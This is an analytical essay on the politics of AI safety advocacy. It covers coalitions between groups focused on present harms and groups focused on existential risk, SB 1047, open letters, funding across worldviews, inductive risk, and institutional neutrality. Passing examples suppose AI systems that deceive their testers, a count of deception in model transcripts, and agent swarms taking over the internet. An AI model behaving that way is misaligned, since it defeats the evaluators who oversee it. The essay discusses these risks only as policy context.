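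Another advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, sent a representative to the association's first conference. The group's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that many speakers thought AI was advancing faster than governments' efforts to limit its risks. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. People with opposite priorities can support all ten points, but a lobbyist with twenty minutes to brief a senator has to decide which to raise first.

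## Does a divided field lose influence or spread its bets?

Many organisations that work on AI risk cover only one kind of harm, so their influence depends partly on how they treat each other. For example, a lobbyist with only twenty minutes can leave some demands to allied groups, if she has any. Some people think the organisations' divisions lose them votes and credibility. Others think the organisations are too much alike, and that a more divided field would be safer.

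### Two groups of 30%

A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum debate, who was more concerned about present harms, argued for working together. Suppose 30% of a council's members worry about present harms and another 30% worry about existential risk. Neither group can pass anything if they spend their time attacking each other's priorities, but if they combine their demands in one bill, they have a majority and both get what they want.

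The package passes only if nearly all members of both groups vote for it. Suppose the two groups have 60 votes on a council of 100 and need 51 to pass a bill. The bill gives welfare claimants a right of appeal and requires a licence to train the most powerful AI models. Six members who care about present harms vote against it because they think licences protect big companies from competition. Four who care about existential risk vote against it because they think the appeals will cost too much. The bill gets 50 votes and fails.

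The example also assumes that no one belongs to both groups. If ten members worry about both kinds of risk, the groups together have only 50 votes. It also assumes that nobody else will vote with either group. If a modest bill on welfare software could attract 21 of the other 70 members, the first group could pass it without the second. Adding the licence might drive those 21 away.

Trust also matters, and the participant thought distrust was already so entrenched that the best time to build an alliance was several years earlier. A single bill reduces the need for trust, because neither group can secure its own half and then oppose the other's. But advocacy groups still have to persuade legislators to pass the bill, and experts who publicly call each other's concerns imaginary give a reluctant legislator an excuse to do nothing.

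### Sharing one reputation

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), the policy commentator Leicht argued that AI safety groups were not divided enough. The same few donors had chosen which groups to fund, the staff came from a few elite universities, and new groups copied successful ones. When some groups adopted a policy or a slogan, most of the others did too. Outsiders therefore saw a single movement, and a scandal or a bad bill from one group damaged them all.

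Suppose ten groups each have a 5% chance of a serious scandal this year. Each group's chance of damage is 5% if the public can tell them apart, but about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if any scandal hurts all ten. Groups that look alike also share the credit for successes, as Leicht acknowledges, but the shared risk makes it hard for any of them to try something bold.

Leicht wants groups that differ enough to take separate risks. One could be openly Republican, so that the party would consult it on strategy and consider its staff for government jobs. Another could ally with workers who fear for their jobs. A single group would struggle to do both, because unions would want it to be sceptical of technology. Security officials might then dismiss it as part of a left-wing campaign to slow progress. A group could also specialise in one danger, such as cyberattacks. If the danger became serious, policymakers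 would turn to that group because it had warned of it early, and if it didn't, only that group would lose credibility.

An AI safety group that allies with a political party may be betting on one of its factions. Texas Public Radio describes a split in President Trump's coalition, in which he and his advisers mostly favour faster AI development while parts of his base fear that powerful AI companies will undermine the American economy. A conservative AI safety group would have to decide which side to please.

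Separate reputations also give less protection if the groups still depend on the same donor, whose disgrace would hurt all of them. Leicht hopes that more distinctive groups would find new donors, since far more people fund partisan organisations or security or labour work than fund AI safety. He admits that attempts to diversify the field's funding haven't been very successful.

### Experts, researchers and campaigners

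Leicht also wants to divide the work differently. Many AI safety organisations tell the public what experts agree on, research policies, lobby for the policies they prefer and campaign for public support. He thinks these jobs interfere with each other.

- Experts who state a scientific consensus need to look neutral. If they work closely with lobbyists, opponents can dismiss them as "doomers" selling a policy. Leicht's model for this job is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of climate science.
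- Policy researchers want both parties to read their work and may hope for technical posts in government. Lobbyists often do better by taking sides.
- Campaigners sometimes need to shock people. An official who has just scraped protesters' paint off her coat won't want advice from the organisation that threw it.

He accepts that some think tanks successfully combine research with advocacy. This can work when few people know about an issue, when the parties already agree on the aim and need technical help, or when a think tank supplies ideas to its own party. He thought none of these conditions applied to AI safety in 2025.

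Combining research and public campaigning in one organization can be awkward, as the Center for AI Safety found. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, the center hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. If he had worked for a separate campaign group, that group might have withstood the controversy more easily, and the center would have had less to disown.

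But separation can remove a useful check. A researcher who shares an office with a campaigner can tell her before a speech that one of her claims is false. If they work for different organisations and avoid each other to protect their reputations, he may not hear the claim until she makes it in public. Leicht thinks groups should criticise each other in public, which would partly solve this problem and help convince outsiders that the groups really differ. He warns that pretending to disagree would rarely fool anyone.

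### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

Leicht supports his argument with a comparison to climate activism. When Extinction Rebellion stages an extreme protest, he says, some groups known mainly for caring about the climate suffer a political backlash, while groups with a more distinct focus escape it. He cites no proof for his claim that Extinction Rebellion's actions are "provably counterproductive".

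Experiments are more encouraging for moderate groups. In 2022 the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some of them also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderate group got more support when the radical group used tactics such as destroying property. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison, although its description hadn't changed. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

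A later study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would provide, because something else could have influenced both changes.

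These results give some reason to doubt that extreme protest reduces public support for moderate groups, though Leicht claims only that some climate groups suffer a backlash. They also fit his broader view that a movement can benefit from groups with different tactics, as long as people can tell them apart. But neither study measured whether officials became less willing to meet the moderates, the harm he worries about most. People also know climate groups better than AI safety groups and may find the climate groups easier to tell apart.

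Actual violence could have a different effect. In April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to Transformer, he had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the AI race. PauseAI condemned the attack but still had to answer for a man who had only used its chat. Transformer notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

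Opponents can also deliberately blur the differences between groups. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, critics began attacking former employees, organisations and public figures who warn about AI. Johnston writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups helped spread these attacks. Zvi thought, in *AI #189*, that the critics were targeting anyone associated with any form of AI safety, and effective altruism above all. Both writers sympathise with the people under attack.

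The backlash supports Leicht's view that these groups share one another's risks, but it casts some doubt on his remedy. Critics variously accused the groups of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas and of protecting OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. A critic who makes all these accusations may not care that one group is conservative. Distinct politics would help more with a fair-minded official who wants to know which group she is dealing with.

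### The pause letter and its critics

Several public campaigns have tried to unite people with different worries about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

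Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell refused for nearly the opposite reason. They had written "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on large language models that led to Gebru's departure from Google. In their reply, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including marking AI-generated media so people can recognise it. But they thought its warnings about powerful digital minds spread hype and drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data and the companies responsible. They wanted rules requiring companies to be open about their systems. No leading laboratory paused, but the letter helped prompt members of the European Parliament to call for action of their own.

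Two months later the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a shorter statement on the risk of extinction. Their support made it harder to win over some of the critics. In VentureBeat's *AI experts challenge ‘doomer’ narrative, including ‘extinction risk’ claims*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that such warnings helped companies claim the right to write the rules. Sara Hooker, who led a research non-profit, said existential risk was a "fringe topic" at a major machine learning conference that month, where the few researchers who discussed it felt marginalised. Critics could therefore feel outnumbered in the press, while researchers worried about extinction could feel outnumbered among their colleagues. The voting example considers whether a group's demands repel its partners, but not whether its other allies do.

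### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came closest to the voting example because it was an actual bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed to. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, a separate group concerned with economic power, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by opposing biased risk scores in California's courts. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Musk backed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many investors and some prominent Democrats. Opponents argued that it would hold back innovation or open models, or that the federal government should handle AI safety.

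Both houses passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models. The coalition's majority wasn't enough because a bill also needs the governor's signature, and opponents can concentrate their efforts on one person.

Leicht treats SB 1047 as a bold move by some groups that hurt most of the others when it failed, but it is hard to judge a political gamble by its first result. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The first bill may have made the second seem moderate, or legislators may have learned what Newsom would accept.

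### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. They had very different politics, but the statement was short enough that they could sign it without agreeing on anything else.

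The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed it as too vague to become policy. The companies went on developing more capable systems, and nine months later many of their employees wrote that the industry might be close to automating AI research. The statement did show that a strong demand could attract people from both left and right, which is useful to a campaign for public support. But the signatories did not have to agree on who would enforce the ban, or how anyone would establish that superintelligence was safe without building some of it.

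### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for less and won support from people at the AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says this effort is needed because of competition, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't call for a slowdown now and never mentions extinction.

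More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter within days, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
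| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and many employees who didn't sign may never have considered it. But senior staff signed much more often than others. Zvi noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. He attributes the wide support to the careful wording, which let people sign whether or not they wanted a slowdown yet and whatever their view of the danger.

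The signatories' comments support this. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. This is an incompletely theorised agreement, and it will be harder to maintain once someone proposes a specific tool. Ball had criticised the earlier statement, but he signed this one because he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

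OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed the letter. Four days before the letter appeared, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a rival appeal for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. The two letters don't directly contradict each other, but pacing would be harder to enforce if the strongest models were free to download.

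Some critics on the left rejected both letters. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that they take private ownership of AI for granted and don't address whether the public may refuse it. It warns that government-backed pacing would make a few companies indispensable by letting them help define the dangers and write the rules. Gebru made a similar complaint that autumn, after President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports her view that the companies wanted to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws.

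Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to such suspicions by pointing out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings aren't just a sales trick, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a licence that only four companies can afford would protect those four even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

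It is too early to credit the letter with much. Altman said the same week that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack a week before the letter came out, and the hack alone could have prompted both statements. Executives signed voluntary standards at the White House, which are much less than the government-backed international effort the letter requested.

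### How big a tent?

All these campaigns sought support from people who didn't share the organisers' main worry. Transformer argues AI safety needs to go much further and join the public's campaigns over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people in March 2026, and existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says AI safety can never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with larger groups. He blames both job loss and surveillance on a few billionaires having too much power and no guardrails.

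Leicht, whom Transformer also interviewed, fears that a movement for everyone's concerns would drop existential risk from its demands, and he cautions that popular causes such as a ban on new data centres don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a badly run campaign could waste the experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, which he considers the field's best assets. McCoy replies that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape it. The two fears are compatible, since a law could leave out existential risk if the people worried about it stayed away or if their allies traded it for something else.

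In 2025 Leicht wanted some groups to ally with workers and make outrageous claims in public. That is consistent with his position, because he wanted a few separate groups to take those risks, whereas a single mass movement would again tie everyone's reputation together.

By September a broader coalition had begun to form anyway. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that the more technocratic people in AI safety had hesitated to work with Bernie Sanders or the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The left had distrusted them because it saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies. Sun thinks Sanders did more than anyone to change this, and that anger about data centres had prepared the public to care about the Hugging Face hack. Her fellow guest Nathan Lambert doubts that people cared so much about the hack itself and worries that advocates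 were using it to support much more extreme stories.

Candidates who favoured regulation did well in the November elections by talking about jobs, children and data centres, which is some evidence that a broad campaign can win votes. This doesn't rebut Leicht's objection, which is about what the resulting laws will contain.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also wrote that autumn about whom the AI safety movement should include. In AI as Normal Technology, they share the movement's concern about neglected catastrophes and even think Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents could take over the entire internet is worth studying. But they think warnings about existential risk are sincere but wrong, and that they harm AI safety. They also object to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as a problem for alignment researchers, because they think AI makes existing dangers worse and that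 society has to strengthen its defences.

They could therefore support a bill to protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks, but probably not a campaign that presented the bill as a defence against extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers a way to attract such people. If laws target failures that inspectors can observe, legislators need not decide whether superintelligence is plausible, and experts in security, ethics and safety engineering can all contribute. This approach serves people like Anders, the deception researcher, less well, because they fear that the most important failures will be ones nobody has observed yet.

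A single coalition is unlikely to include all these people. *Pacing the Frontier* got much of its influence from Amodei and other company leaders, whom McCoy's allies would rather campaign against. Its wording suited engineers who don't want to predict extinction, but a protest needs a clearer enemy and a simpler demand. The best argument for Leicht's approach is that separate organisations can work with each of these audiences.

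### When division becomes fragmentation

A divided field can specialise, with groups doing different jobs or reaching different people, as long as they can still learn from one another and support measures they all want. The field fragments when they can no longer learn from one another or cooperate in this way. The dispute over the pause letter showed some signs of fragmentation, since both sides wanted companies to mark AI-generated media but issued rival statements. Their refusal to sign the same letter wasn't itself a failure, because they disagreed about what the danger was and who was causing it.

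Suppose Ruth, the auditor of welfare software, runs a group allied with trade unions, and Anders runs one that advises defence officials. They never appear together, because each would embarrass the other's allies, but they read each other's reports. When a senator proposes that companies report serious AI incidents, Ruth tells her about wrongly stopped benefits and Anders tells her about systems that deceive their testers. The senator now has two reasons to pass the bill, from people she knows disagree about much else. If Anders instead tells her that benefit errors are trivial, and Ruth tells her that AI takeover is a marketing story, she has an expert's reason to drop each kind of incident from the bill.

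## Can an organisation be neutral on priorities?

A senator who has heard from Ruth and Anders may also want advice from someone who favours neither. An institute that hopes to give such advice has to be neutral on priorities. It could fail to be neutral in what it asserts, which topics it chooses, how it spends its money, or whom it accepts as staff, speakers and authors.

An institute can pass some of these tests and fail others. It might publish fair papers that are all about loss of control, or spend equal sums on both subjects but hire only people who think one of them is a fantasy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that people who refuse to engage with the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics often do so "under the banner of neutrality". These people avoid stating a ranking of priorities, but they still make one when they decide how to spend their money.

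### What outsiders can infer from a budget

Suppose an institute has a budget of B and spends x on present harms and the remaining B − x on existential risk. The director thinks that each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same amount of value, so extra money achieves less and less. If she gives present harms a weight of w and existential risk a weight of 1 − w, she will choose x to maximise

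w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(B − x)

At the best split, she gains nothing by moving another dollar from one programme to the other, so w/x = (1 − w)/(B − x), which gives x = wB. If she spends $3 million out of $10 million on present harms, she is acting as if w were 0.3, even if she has never thought about ranking the two programmes.

With constant returns, the total value would be wx + (1 − w)(B − x). A dollar would always be worth w in one programme and 1 − w in the other, so she would put all $10 million into the programme with the larger weight. She would be indifferent between splits only if w were exactly 0.5.

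Outsiders therefore need to know how quickly returns diminish to work out the weight. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, once a funder already gives tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much might accomplish only about twice as much. At that rate, a split of $3 million and $7 million implies a weight of about 0.36, rather than 0.3, on the cause that receives $3 million.

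The director may also think that one programme is better at solving its problem. Importance here means how much it matters to solve a given fraction of a problem, and effectiveness means the fraction that each doubling of the budget solves. With logarithmic returns, the ratio of the two budgets equals the importance ratio times the effectiveness ratio. The table gives invented ratios for Ruth and Anders, comparing audits of welfare software with research on deception in AI systems.

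| | Importance, audits to deception research | Effectiveness, audits to deception research | Product | Best budget for audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 1/7 | 3/7 | $3 million |
| Anders | 1/7 | 3 | 3/7 | $3 million |

Ruth thinks the harms she audits are three times as important as existential risk, but expects agencies to ignore most audits. Anders thinks existential risk is seven times as important as those harms, but finds that deception research makes slow progress. They reach another incompletely theorised agreement. Both want to spend $3 million on audits, and nobody could tell from the budget which of them had written it.

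The budget still depends on weights. An even split implies that the product is 1, which is as much a judgement as setting it at 3/7. The director can keep her values private and can find a budget that people with different values all accept, but she can't spend the money without treating some value of the product as correct.

Outsiders can also misread the director's own judgement from her budget. If a donor gave the $7 million on condition that it went to deception research, the split may reflect the donor's priorities rather than hers. The best evidence of her judgement is how she spends unrestricted money.

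### Dividing money among worldviews

Open Philanthropy tried to deal with this problem openly. Its co-founder Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible.

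An organisation could instead give each worldview a probability and fund whatever does the most good on average. This can go wrong when the worldviews have no common unit of value. Suppose the director thinks two worldviews are equally likely. On one, Anders's project is a thousand times as valuable as Ruth's because it protects future generations, while on the other, Ruth's is a thousand times as valuable as his because it helps people who are suffering now.

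- If she sets the value of Ruth's project at 1, Anders's is worth either 1,000 or 0.001, which averages about 500. She should fund Anders.
- If she sets the value of Anders's project at 1, Ruth's is worth either 1,000 or 0.001, which also averages about 500. She should fund Ruth.

She has the same beliefs in both calculations, but the choice of unit reverses the result. In a follow-up to Karnofsky's essay, Open Philanthropy described this problem in comparing help for people with help for chickens. If the unit is a human life, much of the money can go to chickens even if there is only a modest chance that they matter, but if the unit is a chicken's life, a modest chance that only humans matter is enough for nearly all of it to go to humans.

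In the follow-up, Open Philanthropy therefore proposed dividing the money into "buckets" and judging the grants in each bucket by its own standard. It expected at least half of its available capital to go to buckets focused on the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", such as the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

Karnofsky also pointed to diminishing returns, which can justify dividing money among worldviews just as they can justify hiring both auditors and deception researchers. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and spending a tenth of the budget on any of the other nine does one unit of good. On his curve of returns, spending everything on the best worldview does ten units of good, and dividing the money equally does 5 + 9 = 14. The best split does nearly 16, with just over half the money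 going to the best worldview. Karnofsky accepted that spending everything on one worldview does more good if it is far better than the rest.

Another of his arguments doesn't require any comparison of value. People with incompatible values, before they know which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's most important causes until returns diminish. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much by her own standard, but each of the others would achieve far more than they could alone.

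This is a good reason to share money, but someone still has to decide whose values count. *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. Anders would fit easily under catastrophic risk. Ruth would be harder to place, since she helps poor people in a rich country and her colleagues care as much about accountability as about measurable wellbeing. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its list isn't exhaustive.

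The organisation acknowledges that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It divides resources according to how credible or well-supported it finds each worldview. This avoids a single ranking of causes but still requires a judgement about the worldviews, which donors can reject by supporting one fund directly. Worldview diversification is a reasonable way to act without choosing one outlook, but it isn't neutral.

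### How much evidence is enough?

Even an institute that only reports the facts and leaves others to rank the risks has to make value judgements, if the philosopher Richard Rudner is right. He argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

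Suppose a laboratory has to declare whether an AI model is safe, and p is the probability that it is. Wrongly declaring it safe costs C, and wrongly declaring it dangerous costs D. The expected cost of "safe" is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of "dangerous" is pD. The laboratory should therefore declare the model safe only if

p > C/(C + D)

If a false reassurance is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a laboratory needs to be more than 99% sure that a model is safe before calling it safe. If it is only four times as harmful, 80% is enough. With the same evidence, a laboratory that is 90% sure would call the model dangerous in the first case and safe in the second.

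An institute can favour one class of risk without mentioning priorities, by requiring less evidence for some warnings than for others. It might publish warnings about AI takeover when it thinks them 5% likely to be right, but refuse to call welfare software biased until it is 95% sure. This difference could be reasonable, because a catastrophe would be much worse than one faulty program, but that reasoning depends on a judgement about how much each kind of harm matters.

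Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that how serious a mistake is depends on how someone uses the result. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and a scientist can't tell from the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" who will receive it. Similarly, an AI laboratory may not know whether a hospital or an army will use its findings.

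Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has made a value judgement. This is his weakest point, because someone can be 90% confident that a model is safe without separately deciding to accept a claim about that confidence.

A better answer to Jeffrey is that the consequences of error may already have affected a probability by the time the laboratory reports it. Suppose testers read 1,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour and find 20 clear cases of deception and 40 that might be deception or confusion. The rate of deception is 2% if they leave out the doubtful cases and 6% if they include them. Testers who fear missing a dangerous model have a reason to include them, and testers who fear delaying a useful one have a reason to leave them out.

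According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers once separated the discovery of an idea from its justification and tried to reserve justification for reason and evidence alone, but they couldn't exclude values from it completely. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's original argument had faults but defends its conclusion for people who advise governments, arguing that they must make value judgements for practical reasons. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, still defends Jeffrey's reply to Rudner and the aim of keeping values out.

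The laboratory can avoid much of the problem by reporting both 2% and 6% and publishing the doubtful transcripts. It still has to decide which cases are doubtful, but this is a much smaller judgement than declaring a model safe. A minister may then ask for a one-word answer, and an adviser who gives one has to choose a threshold. Jeffrey's advice therefore suits a long report better than a short briefing. Rudner wanted scientists to keep aiming for objectivity and to be precise about the value judgements they were making.

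### A report without recommendations

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt at neutrality in assertion. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments requested the review at the 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 100 experts contributed. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that supported it. Leicht recommends a similar separation of expert consensus from advocacy.

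The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. These are the two errors in the formula above. The report leaves governments to decide how much each error matters, and the 2026 edition adds forecasts and scenarios to show the range of possible outcomes. Readers sometimes mistake its descriptions of measures for recommendations. IISD, a sustainable development institute, wrote in its summary that "the report recommends" using several layers of protection.

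However, the choice of topics wasn't neutral. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Roytburg and Miller had already complained that the earlier edition largely neglected bias. Bengio explained that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower review would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

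The new scope includes scams, sexual images made without consent and effects on jobs as well as loss of control, so it doesn't simply favour existential risk over present harms. But a minister who relies on this review alone will read a lot about cyberattacks and very little about a benefits office that treats disabled people unfairly. She may conclude, without being told so, that unfair software is less urgent.

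Any institute has to leave something out. Even Rudner's opponents, who thought scientific method could be free of values, accepted that choosing one problem over another involves a value judgement, but they said this choice came before the science began. An institute that adopts their defence can claim neutrality for its findings but not for its choice of topics.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the government's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes,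 including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

Critics saw a change of priorities. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes technology experts who feared that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute took the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of advanced AI, and warned of their dangers. According to Fortune (2025), Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start.

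If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the announcement mostly made an existing choice of topics explicit. This has some value, since people who care about bias now know to look elsewhere. But Kyle also ranked the risks when he wrote that the institute would study "the most serious risks posed by the technology". He could have said that the institute studied security risks because it had the right staff and partners for them, without implying that bias was less serious.

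Like the organisers of the 2023 summit, Kyle left some harms to other bodies, which is fair only if those bodies get the money and authority they need. His letter names the programmes on bias but doesn't compare their budgets with the institute's. That comparison would help show whether the division of labour disadvantages present harms, as would checking whether a finding of bias can delay a system's use as easily as a finding that it helps people make weapons. The division isn't simply between present and future harms, because Kyle wanted the institute to work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which already happen, and also to consider dangers from the models themselves.

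### Who gets in?

Neutrality in hiring can mean ignoring applicants' priorities or choosing a staff balanced between them, and the two can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply to an institute for ten jobs. Ninety put existential risk first and ten put present harms first, and the two groups are equally skilled. If the director ignores their priorities, she will hire about nine people from the larger group and one from the smaller. If she hires five from each, half of the smaller group will get jobs, but fewer than 6% of the larger group will.

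She also influences who applies. Advertising for experience of testing advanced models will attract more people like Anders, while advertising for experience with welfare claimants will attract more people like Ruth. Spending decisions have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving thinks that working on varied causes attracts staff with diverse perspectives and values, which helps it notice blind spots.

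More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel gives technical feedback, while the writers keep full control of the content. The contributors have very different views of the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were in the writing group. This variety probably makes the discussion of loss of control more careful, but it is a poor substitute for a broad choice of topics, because comments on that discussion will not add a chapter on bias.

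### Declaring priorities

An organisation can also give up neutrality and state its priorities. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while still publishing advice on many others. In April 2025 it announced that its new work would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the reasons: AGI might arrive soon, few people were working on the risks, and there was still time to influence laws and norms.

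The organisation kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, though with a higher bar for inclusion. It planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It described the change as "taking a bet" and accepted that other causes would become more neglected, but hoped that other organisations would take them on. Binksmith, replying to readers on its behalf, hoped that an explicit focus would make clearer which problems it considered most pressing. A student reading its advice can now allow for those views, whereas a broad collection of articles might have looked impartial even though the staff favoured one cause.

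This honesty is useful only if the organisation can still change its mind. In a discussion of the shift, Koehler wrote that it would be hard to stay open to other ways of improving the world while pursuing a chosen one with enough focus. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours said its strategy was based on the possibility of "AGI by 2030". It then changed the wording to "within the next decade" because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. The strategy stayed the same, which may be reasonable, since 2033 is still soon for someone choosing a career. But outsiders can't tell how much later the forecast would have had to be for the strategy to change.

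When 80,000 Hours announced the shift, one reader, untanglerfish, proposed that it publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, though it also set a fairly high threshold for changing course. Specific conditions would make a promise to do so easier to check, but they could also force a change for a bad reason, such as a fall in investment caused by a banking crisis.

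### Protected dissent, fixed shares and published reasons

An organisation with declared priorities can protect the people who reject them. It could give a few dissenters long contracts, their own budget and the right to publish without the director's approval, and make it their main job to look for evidence that the priorities are wrong. Open Philanthropy lists openness to errors in its worldview among its operating values, but encouragement is not enough protection for an employee who doubts the worldview if it comes from the person who sets her salary.

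Protecting dissenters costs money that the organisation believes it could spend better elsewhere, and it can embarrass the organisation when a dissenter criticises a campaign in public. It may also achieve nothing if the director reads the dissenters' reports every year but never reallocates any money, in which case she gains a reputation for openness while giving up fairly little. She could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to answer each report in writing and to let her board settle the largest disagreements.

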